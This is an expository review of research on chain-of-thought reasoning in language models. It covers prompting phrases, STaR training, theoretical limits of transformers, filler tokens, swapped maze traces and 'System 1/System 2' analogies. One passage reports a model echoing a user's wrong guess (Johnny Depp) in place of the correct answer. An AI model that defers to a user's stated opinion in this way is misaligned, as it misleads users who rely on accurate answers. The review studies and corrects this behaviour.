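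*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but stated as fact, without testing it, that a chain of thought "emulates the thought processes of human reasoners". People still argue about whether "reasoning" is the right word. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) kept the quotation marks around it even after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

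### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues showed that the solved examples were not essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. To get a final answer, they then gave the model the question and the resulting text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With a version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompting with eight examples that included chains of thought still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

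They compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase added after the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (no phrase) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

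A phrase seems to help when the text most likely to follow it is a worked solution. This is a simpler explanation than that the model followed the winning phrase as advice, as a pupil might. "First," gives no advice about thinking and did almost as well, while "Let's think" did 20 points worse. The explanation also fits what Reynolds and McDonell had said about openings, and one of the phrases in the table came from their paper. The comparison with humans spread anyway. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a review of such techniques, said that a model, "much like a human", can benefit from more detailed and logical steps.

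Some of the reported gains depended partly on how the prompt asked for the final answer. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it. The model scored 12.8% without the phrase, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 91.4% with it. When the team asked for the final answer in different words, the score without the phrase rose to 53.8% and the score with it fell to 87.8%. The same change hardly affected the gain on MultiArith.

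With the phrase, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". The test's answer was "child's room". The model also sometimes reached the right answer to an arithmetic problem, then kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

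### Training on the traces that worked

Prompting leaves a model unchanged, so the user has to supply the right examples or phrase every time. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on traces it had written itself. Their paper opens with the claim that human decisions often result from "extended chains of thought", and cites William James and a 1984 book by Ericsson and Simon. It does not repeat the conditions that Ericsson and Simon had set for trusting what people say, and the method makes no use of them. It is a loop:

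1. The model sees a few examples with written steps, then writes a trace and an answer for each question in a large collection.
2. A program keeps every trace that ended in the correct answer.
3. Where the model failed, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. The program keeps the successful ones and removes the hint.
4. The researchers train the original model on all the traces they have kept, and use the improved model to start again.

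They called the third step "rationalization", which ordinarily means finding reasons for a conclusion one already holds. Nisbett and Wilson thought their shoppers had done this with the stockings. The model then trains on those reasons as though it had generated them before it had the answer.

Without the hints, the loop is close to outcome-based reinforcement learning. For a question x, a trace r, the model's answer a and the correct answer y, each attempt pushes the parameters in the direction

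1[a = y] × ∇ log p(r, a | x)

The first factor is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second is the direction of change that makes this trace and answer more probable.

The team used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA it scored 60.0% after training to answer directly and 72.5% after STaR, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times its size. STaR without the hints reached 68.8%. On GSM8K the score rose only from 5.8% to 10.7%. GPT-J's results before fine-tuning also complicate the claim that chains of thought need a very large model. Examples with written steps raised its score on CommonsenseQA from 20.9% to 36.6%, but made almost no difference on GSM8K.

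Because the program checked only answers, it kept some traces with poor reasoning. With five options, a model can be right a fifth of the time by luck. Some traces were circular, arguing that an option was the answer because it had a property the answer must have. When the team sampled more varied traces instead of giving hints, more of them reached correct answers through bad reasoning. In the addition task, the scratchpads drifted into nonsense and the model stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues called filtering out bad reasoning an open problem. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still used STaR as its main point of comparison, noted that this kind of training also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

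Twenty online workers compared explanations and were much more likely to prefer STaR's to those written by people. Zelikman and colleagues thought this showed how hard it is to get good explanations out of people, not that the model explained things as well as a person can. The builders of expert systems had also discovered this difficulty.

Over the next few years, training largely replaced prompting as the way to get a model to write out its steps. Prompts had been easy to try but hard to design, and MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* said the work "feels more like art than science". By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, developers routinely trained models on text with the steps written out. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, produced lines of "thinking" before its answer without the user having to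 ask for steps. Developers of later reasoning models relied heavily on outcome-based reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues had written their examples to look like a person's thoughts, but under this kind of training nobody has to decide what the steps should look like. The model still picks up human ways of solving problems from the text it first learned to write from.

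## Whether the words in the trace do the work

Outcome-based training does not directly reward or penalize what a trace contains, so it is less clear that the content is what helps. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper, compares the chain of thought to human "thinking out loud", in which "intermediate steps that are spoken feed back into reasoning". If traces help in that way, their content should matter, since saying the steps of a different sum does not help someone work out a restaurant tip.

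A trace that feeds back into the computation is more like working on paper than like thinking aloud as Ericsson and Simon described it. One explanation is that traces help by getting around the limits of a single forward pass. This explanation doesn't depend on a comparison with people, and the theory of computation makes it precise.

### What written steps add to a computation

Most language models are transformers, networks that can do a great many operations side by side but only as many in succession as their layers allow. This makes some simple problems hard. Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and a list of instructions rearranges them:

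| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the row | D C A B E |

A model that writes down the row after every instruction can work through a long list, because each new row depends only on the previous row and one instruction. A model that answers at once has to do everything within its layers. It can save time by merging each pair of neighbouring instructions into one rearrangement, then merging the results in pairs until one remains. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but the model has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no method could manage with a fixed number of rounds.

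Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five items. Models that wrote the result of each rearrangement learned the task well.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so Li and colleagues added a control. They trained some models to predict the intermediate results but never fed those results back in as input. These models did not solve the problem well either, so the benefit came from reading the earlier results. Shallow models trained this way did manage lists of moderate length when the task was to add up numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, which a network can do largely in parallel.

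Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided it first writes about T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and the transformer reads it as input in later passes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes, relative to the length n of the input:

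| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known reasoning problem that benefits |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, which includes the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a fixed power of n |

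The abilities in the last two rows depend on a slight change to the standard design. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token for each step of the machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, similarly reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately within TC⁰, while a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine.

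School mathematics falls on the difficult side of this line. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines how transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do either directly for long inputs unless its size grows faster than any power of the input's length. A transformer of constant size with four or five layers can do both if it writes out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. In the paper's experiments, models without written steps mostly scored below 60%. Models that wrote out the steps learned to produce whole solutions, and also solved longer problems than they had seen in training.

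The impossibility theorems depend on unproved conjectures and apply only when the input is long enough, and a model with dozens of layers can solve many everyday problems in one pass. The positive theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

The theory does require the tokens to carry correct intermediate results. If a model writes the wrong row of cups, the next pass starts from the wrong row. But the tokens don't have to resemble human thoughts, and a token can be the output of a single logic gate.

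### Facts that rarely appear together

Written steps also help with questions that need very few. "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes two steps, which a large network could plausibly do in one pass. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) looks for the explanation in the training data. An encyclopedia's page on France gives the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen many times.

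In probability terms, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C. If A and C rarely appear together in training, the model has little basis for a direct estimate. It can go through an intermediate fact B instead:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. The formula is exact if A gives no further information about C once B is known. Prystawski and colleagues proved, for a simple chain of variables, that going through the intermediate ones gives a less biased estimate than the direct route.

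They then trained transformers on artificial worlds of 100 randomly connected variables, with each training example showing only some of the variables. They tested the models on pairs of related variables that had never appeared together in training. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates only when each training example had shown a cluster of closely connected variables. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models given the ideal ones. Models that trained on small clusters and reasoned in steps also needed much less data than models trained on all the variables together.

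Prystawski and colleagues draw a parallel with people, who experience only what is near them in time and space but can reason about distant things. The parallel concerns what people and models have had the chance to learn from, so it doesn't depend on traces resembling human thought. It also explains why the content of a trace matters. A sentence about Paris helps with the question because it connects the two facts, which a sentence about Berlin would not do.

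### Dots in place of words

The simplest way to separate the effect of the words from the effect of extra computation is to keep the tokens and remove their meaning. In their control, Wei and colleagues had the model write dots, one for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. Because the dots did not help, they concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of the trace.

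In one other variation, the model wrote only the equation before answering. This did little for GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is much of the difficulty, but it helped on problems with one or two steps. In the other, the model wrote the chain of thought after the answer, which was no better than leaving it out. The benefit of the chain therefore came from more than reminding the model of relevant knowledge.

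Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a transformer could learn to use dots at all. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list (0,5), (7,5), (2,2), (1,3), the last three items add up to (10,10), which counts as (0,0), so the answer is yes. The transformer was small, with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 items, it scored 66% when it answered at once, which was close to chance, and 100% when it wrote dots first.

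The dots helped because the network still computes internal numbers at every dot. At one dot it can add the first and second items, and at another the first and third. The next layer can then check whether some third item completes any of these pairs. No sum depends on another, so the network can compute them all in parallel. In a second task, the filler was mostly the question repeated back. With this filler, 93.6% of answers were correct, compared with 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% when the model answered immediately.

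The models learned to use the dots only when half of the training examples showed the pair sums written out, in a format that treated every pair separately. Models trained only on examples with dots reached about 71%, no better than models without dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on chains closer to human reasoning, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, the models failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

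The two studies are compatible because dots and words add different kinds of computation. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom one. Dots therefore allow more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that even a very large number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Wei and colleagues' dots failed.

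That explanation is probably incomplete for Wei and colleagues' word problems. These need only a few steps, which should fit within the layers of a very large model. Their models had also never learned to use dots, which may have mattered more.

Results from newer models support this. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without special training. A typical problem would be to find 3y − 79 if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of such problems when it answered at once and 61% with filler between the question and the answer. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%.

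The choice of filler mattered little, as long as it was regular. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, while scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse on one task. Filler before the question didn't help. The gains also varied a lot. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it improved only from 21% to 24%.

Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal numbers and could often read off intermediate values, such as the value of y, at the filler positions, where the text was only dots. To check whether the model used these values, they copied the internal numbers at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the problem the numbers came from. Most of the changed answers therefore matched neither problem, but the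 dots were clearly part of the calculation.

The same method showed that dots and written steps work differently. With dots, the intermediate values appeared layer by layer in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread across more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So even when meaningless tokens help a model solve a problem, it can do a different calculation when it writes out real steps.

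### Mazes with the wrong traces

Other researchers kept the form of the reasoning in the prompt's solved examples but made some of the steps incorrect. Li and colleagues cite studies, including Wang and colleagues (2022), in which chain-of-thought prompting still helped under these conditions. This shows that the examples don't have to teach a valid method. Errors in the model's own trace could still do harm, though, because a model can read a faulty example and then write correct steps for the new question.

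A team at Arizona State University therefore changed the traces used in training. It is hard to judge whether a long trace in English is valid, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which a program can check every step. The model has to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that gives each cell n a score:

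f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h(n) estimates the remaining distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A cell six moves from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, scores 6 + 7 = 13. A* keeps a list of cells to explore. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list. The trace records each of these actions, and it is valid only if every action follows the rules and the search reaches the goal. The path in the answer must also match the one the search found.

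The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only mazes and correct paths. A second also saw the correct A* trace for each maze. For a third, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's trace. The table shows how often each model found a path when Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes.

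| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Many long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The swapped traces worked about as well as the correct ones, and both were far better than no traces. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. Its traces generally began at the wrong starting point and often went through walls, but it still gave a correct path afterward.

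The difference was larger when the team trained new models on mazes with randomly placed walls. On other mazes of that kind, the model trained on correct traces scored 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%. On caves with loops, they scored 62.1% and 95.4%. The model trained on swapped traces also scored higher in a second run from different starting parameters.

Models trained on correct traces also sometimes gave correct paths without a valid trace, though this result is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. On mazes like those in training, the association between correct paths and valid traces was strong, with 97.7% of the first model's correct paths coming with a fully valid trace. It was weaker on harder problems. In a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, the figure fell from 87.9% for traces of familiar length to 51.8% for the longest. The first model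 also sometimes failed to use a good trace. In about 8% of its responses, the trace followed the rules but the model then gave a different path from the one found in the trace.

The team also applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to the models and got similar results. On mazes like those in training, the model with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5%, though all its traces were still invalid. The model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

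It's not clear why the wrong trace helps. A trace unrelated to the current maze can hardly store intermediate results about it, but it could serve the same purpose as dots, since these traces often run to thousands of tokens and leave a lot of room for parallel work. Alternatively, training on any maze traces might teach a model about coordinates, neighbours and distances, which a model that sees only paths has less chance to learn. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

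Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency may matter more than correctness. As they swapped a larger proportion of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion approached 100%. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a trace may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a problem more like those the model was trained on. The trace would not have to make sense to a reader to do this.

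### Traces that carry information

The same paper contains evidence against extending the maze results to larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on general text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

This time, training on swapped traces gave worse results than training on correct ones for all five kinds of maze, and worse results than training on answers alone for four of them. On mazes with long corridors, the model scored 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped ones and 78.2% with answers only. On caves with loops, however, it scored higher with answers only (61.5%) than with correct traces (53.4%).

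Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, since fine-tuning on swapped traces was still far better than no fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on answers alone was also far better than no fine-tuning, so the comparison is no evidence that the swapped traces themselves helped. They also warn that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on maze problems, which would make the effect of any trace harder to measure.

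Valmeekam and colleagues report similar results outside mazes. They cite a companion study, *Interpretable traces, unexpected outcomes* (2026), in which Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati fine-tuned pretrained models on traces for question answering. Together with the Qwen3-8B experiment, this suggests that the effect of a wrong trace in a pretrained model depends on the task.

Giving a trace to a different model is another way to test whether it contains anything useful. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the stronger models scored between 70% and 84% on their own and the weaker ones between 16% and 46%. With a complete trace, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones on average.

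Some of this was copying, as a full trace usually contains the answer. To find out how much, Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. In one condition, the weaker model had to answer immediately from what it had seen. When it eventually got an AIME problem right, in 94.5% of cases it first did so only once the answer had appeared in the trace. In the other condition, the weaker model could continue the reasoning itself, and in 88% of cases it first reached the right answer before that answer had appeared in the trace. The weaker model could have solved some of these problems without help, but its accuracy generally rose as it saw more of the trace, so the partial reasoning was useful.

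The result was similar for logic puzzles, in which the solver works out several facts, such as who lives in which house and what they own. When the weaker models had to answer at once, they had typically seen 83% of the parts of the answer before they first got the whole puzzle right, compared with 38% when they could continue reasoning.

Unlike the swapped maze traces, traces from these models contain information that another model can use. But this doesn't show that the stronger model relied on that information itself. A textbook solution would also help a weaker model, even if the person who wrote it had first reached the answer another way.

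Some studies examine more directly how a model uses its own trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential sentences in a trace. Cheng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that traces have a meaningful internal structure. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and found that it used the intermediate values it had written.

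The maze experiments show that a small transformer trained from scratch can benefit from training on traces that have nothing to do with the problem. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in large models, which have learned from a great deal of human text in which the steps of a solution usually lead to the answer. Some large models use dots more easily than small ones, which needed special training to do so. But training on swapped traces, which worked better than training on answers alone in small models, mostly worked worse in Qwen3-8B.

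For large models, the theory of computation is a better guide to when the content of the trace has to matter. If a problem needs more successive steps than a model's layers can perform, the tokens have to carry results from one pass to the next, so filler dots or the trace of another maze won't be enough. If the layers can perform all the steps, the model may reach the answer without using what it writes. Even on long problems, the theory requires only that later passes can use the tokens, not that the model uses them according to the meaning a person would read in them.

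## Fast and slow thinking becomes "System 2" AI

AI researchers often say that a model which writes a trace before answering is using "System 2". The term comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thought (System 1) from slow, deliberate thought (System 2). Besides extra computation, the comparison implies that a model which answers at once relies on something like intuition, and that a model which writes first should avoid the mistakes intuition causes.

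### The theory and its popular version

The theory is best known from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to the blog post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Kahneman assigns 2 + 2 to System 1 and 17 × 24 to System 2.

Psychologists often illustrate the difference with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In the popular account, System 1 produces the wrong answer and people get it right only if System 2 corrects it. Kahneman's advice, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises it, is to notice the signs of danger, slow down and call on System 2. But he didn't think System 2 could be relied on to catch errors. *Financial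 markets as a Le Bonian crowd during boom-and-bust episodes* (2025), a paper on behavioural finance, quotes him calling its monitoring "normally quite lax".

Evans and Stanovich, two leading dual-process theorists, hold a narrower version. Keith Stanovich introduced the terms "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral names for what several theories had in common. Both theorists had stopped using the terms by the time they wrote *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), because the terms suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They use "Type 1 and Type 2 processes" instead, and distinguish the features that define each type from those that often accompany it.

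| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself, without working memory | Needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking |
| Common but not essential | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, biased | Slow, serial, conscious, correct |

Working memory is short-term memory in active use. Hypothetical thinking depends on keeping what we imagine separate from what we believe. For example, someone can picture knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without believing that the apple has fallen.

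Evans and Stanovich list several fallacies about their own theory. One is that Type 1 processes cause all biases and Type 2 processes always give correct answers. Another is that a fast response must come from a Type 1 process.

### Critics and a revision

Some psychologists doubt that there are two types of thinking. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Keren and Schul questioned whether two-system theories were coherent and supported by evidence. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh repeated their earlier argument that psychologists should abandon the typology because nobody has shown that the supposed features of each type go together.

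One of their examples, which the blog post repeats, is a skilled typist, who always intends to type but doesn't consciously monitor the keys. Typing is therefore unconscious, like System 1, and intentional, like System 2. The first response to the bat-and-ball puzzle is also mixed. People can't help thinking of 10 cents, but they think of it only because they are trying to solve the puzzle.

Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, replied that current theorists had already rejected this list of features and that the theory needs only one defining distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature has no predictive value if it doesn't correlate with anything else. They also quoted recent papers in which the same psychologists still described Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow. This answers the 2018 reply well, but it works less well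 against Evans and Stanovich, who expected some of the features to occur together under certain conditions.

Wim De Neys, who had signed the 2018 reply, later questioned a more basic assumption, arguing in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) that people can often reach the supposedly deliberate answer by intuition. In a large study he cites, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on classic bias problems only from 62% to 52%. In other experiments, people gave the first answer that came to mind, under time pressure or while memorising something else, and could then reconsider. Those who were right in the end had often been right the first time. De Neys concedes that nobody can be sure participants had not deliberated before their first answer.

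He also identified a logical problem. If only System 2 can find the right answer, a person would need System 2 to discover that System 1 had gone wrong, and so would have to turn it on before knowing that they needed it. His solution is that System 1 can produce both answers, with different strengths I1 and I2 between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

and deliberation starts when U passes a threshold. Suppose that "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2. Then U is only 0.3, and the person says 10 cents without further thought. If practice has raised "5 cents" to 0.8, U is 0.9 and the person probably stops to think. Deliberation then changes the strengths until U falls below the threshold again. It won't necessarily correct a mistake, because people also use it to find reasons for their first answer.

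### Expert Iteration

Machine learning researchers were using the popular version by 2017. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) wrote that people learn a board game by combining the two systems. Intuition picks out promising moves to study, and repeated study improves intuition. They built a program on this pattern for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

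A neural network looks at a position and immediately gives every move a probability, which they compare to System 1. A tree search, their System 2, simulates thousands of games from the position to find out which moves tend to win. The training method, Expert Iteration, combines them in a loop:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The search examines each position and records how often it explored each move.
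3. The network trains to predict those records.
4. The search uses the improved network to choose which moves to explore, and the loop starts again.

Without the network, the search repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

r/n + c × √(log N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, r is their total reward, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the search has rarely tried. The search adds a third term, 100 × p/(n + 1), where p is the probability the network gives the move. If p is 0.3, this term starts at 30 and shrinks to 0.1 after 299 tries, so the network guides the search mainly at the beginning.

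A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%. After the full training loop, the program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

This explanation does not depend on the psychology. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes Expert Iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration, a general technique for repeatedly improving how a program chooses its actions. It notes that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, also uses tree search in this way.

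The comparison with people fits in one respect, because the network learns to produce quickly what the search found slowly, much as De Neys thinks people turn deliberate answers into intuitions through practice. However, the search ran 10,000 simulations per move, which is very different from human deliberation with a small working memory.

### From new designs to new prompts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, brought the terms to a much larger audience in December 2019 with a lecture called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He argued that neural networks were already good at fast, intuitive tasks and that researchers should extend them to deliberate reasoning. Later papers such as *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that a complete account of intelligence needs both systems.

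By 2023, researchers were also applying the "System 2" label to ways of prompting an existing network, such as Tree of Thoughts. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) proposed another in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. They blamed attention, the mechanism through which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a text, for letting irrelevant text influence answers. In one example, a user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model answers Johnny Depp, although the correct answer is Keanu Reeves.

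In System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the prompt, leaving out opinions or irrelevant details, and then answers from the rewritten prompt alone. In the example, the rewritten prompt no longer mentions Johnny Depp, and the model gives the right answer.

On 200 factual questions with added opinions, this raised the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-70B-chat from 62.8% to 80.3%. The model scored 82.0% on the same questions without the opinions, so the rewriting recovered nearly all of the loss. On math problems with an irrelevant sentence about the same topic, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%. The method also removes helpful hints, so the ordinary prompt worked better when the user had suggested the correct answer.

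Weston and Sukhbaatar called the attention mechanism "analogous to system 1 reasoning in humans" and compared rewriting the prompt to System 2's deliberate effort. But the same network rewrites the prompt, using the attention mechanism they wanted to correct. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) warns that System 2 Attention has little to do with attention in the technical sense. "Rewrite the prompt first" would have been an adequate name, since the method helps by removing opinions from the prompt so that the model can't repeat them.

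When OpenAI launched o1, it compared the model to a person who thinks for a long time before answering a hard question. The psychological terms "System 1" and "System 2" have since become common, even in paper titles. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) cites papers on "harnessing" System 2 reasoning and on aligning language models to both systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accepts the distinction as an "organizing metaphor" but warns against treating the systems as sharply separate parts of the mind.

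Papers apply the metaphor of fast and slow thinking to different things. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which studies models that operate a computer through its screen, applies it to how much the model reasons. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies it to how narrowly a prompt defines the task.

| Work | What resembles System 1 | What resembles System 2 |
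|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues | A network choosing a move at once | A tree search |
| Weston and Sukhbaatar | The attention mechanism | A model rewriting its prompt |
| *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* | A model without extended reasoning | A model set to reason at length |
| *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* | A model with a narrow prompt | A model with an open prompt |

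A result about one of these pairs therefore says little about the others, even though the papers share a vocabulary.

### One network, run for longer

Expert Iteration has two distinct mechanisms, a network and a search, but in a typical reasoning model the slow mode is the same kind of network writing more tokens before the answer. *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chain of thought may imitate System 2 imperfectly "via the continuous application of System 1".

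Human deliberation may also consist of fast steps. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues that a person working out 17 × 24 strings together quick results such as 10 × 24 = 240 and keeps them in working memory. If that is right, a model's reasoning trace is comparable to working memory, since it holds the results that later steps need. However, this is another theory based partly on introspection, because it draws on how arithmetic feels to the blog post's author.

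The popular comparison usually relies on speed, which Evans and Stanovich don't regard as a defining feature. Their criterion, the use of working memory, is hard to apply to a language model, because a model that answers immediately can already draw on everything in its prompt. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* says that the human limit on attention does not carry over to transformers. Psychologists also disagree about whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, a debate De Neys (2021) reviewed in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*. For a single network, the difference between a 100-token trace and a 1,000-token trace looks like one of degree.

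Developers have packaged the two modes differently. DeepSeek released V3 for direct answers and R1 as a separate reasoning model that always writes a trace. In February 2025, Anthropic put both modes into one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said that people use "a single brain" for quick responses and deep reflection, and that reasoning should likewise be part of one model. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI added a router, which sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

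The fact that people have a single brain doesn't settle how to build a language model. Evans and Stanovich also think that one brain carries out both types of process, but a company selling two models and a router could cite their theory just as easily. Whether a single model works better is an engineering question about cost and accuracy.

A router also has the problem that De Neys found in theories of human thinking. It has to predict whether a question needs the slow model before the slow model has answered. Developers can deal with this by running both models on many past questions and training the router on the results, but people often lack that kind of feedback.

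### Whether the slow mode removes biases

If a trace works like System 2 in the popular account, it should weaken the biases attributed to System 1. Liu and colleagues tested four models for gender stereotypes by asking who the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication." The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was when the right answer fitted an occupational stereotype than when it went against one.

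| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.7 | 12.9 |

Writing out steps reduced the gap by roughly a third in every model, mostly because the models did better on sentences that went against the stereotype. This supports the popular account, but a substantial bias remained. These were also ordinary models with an added prompt rather than models trained to reason.

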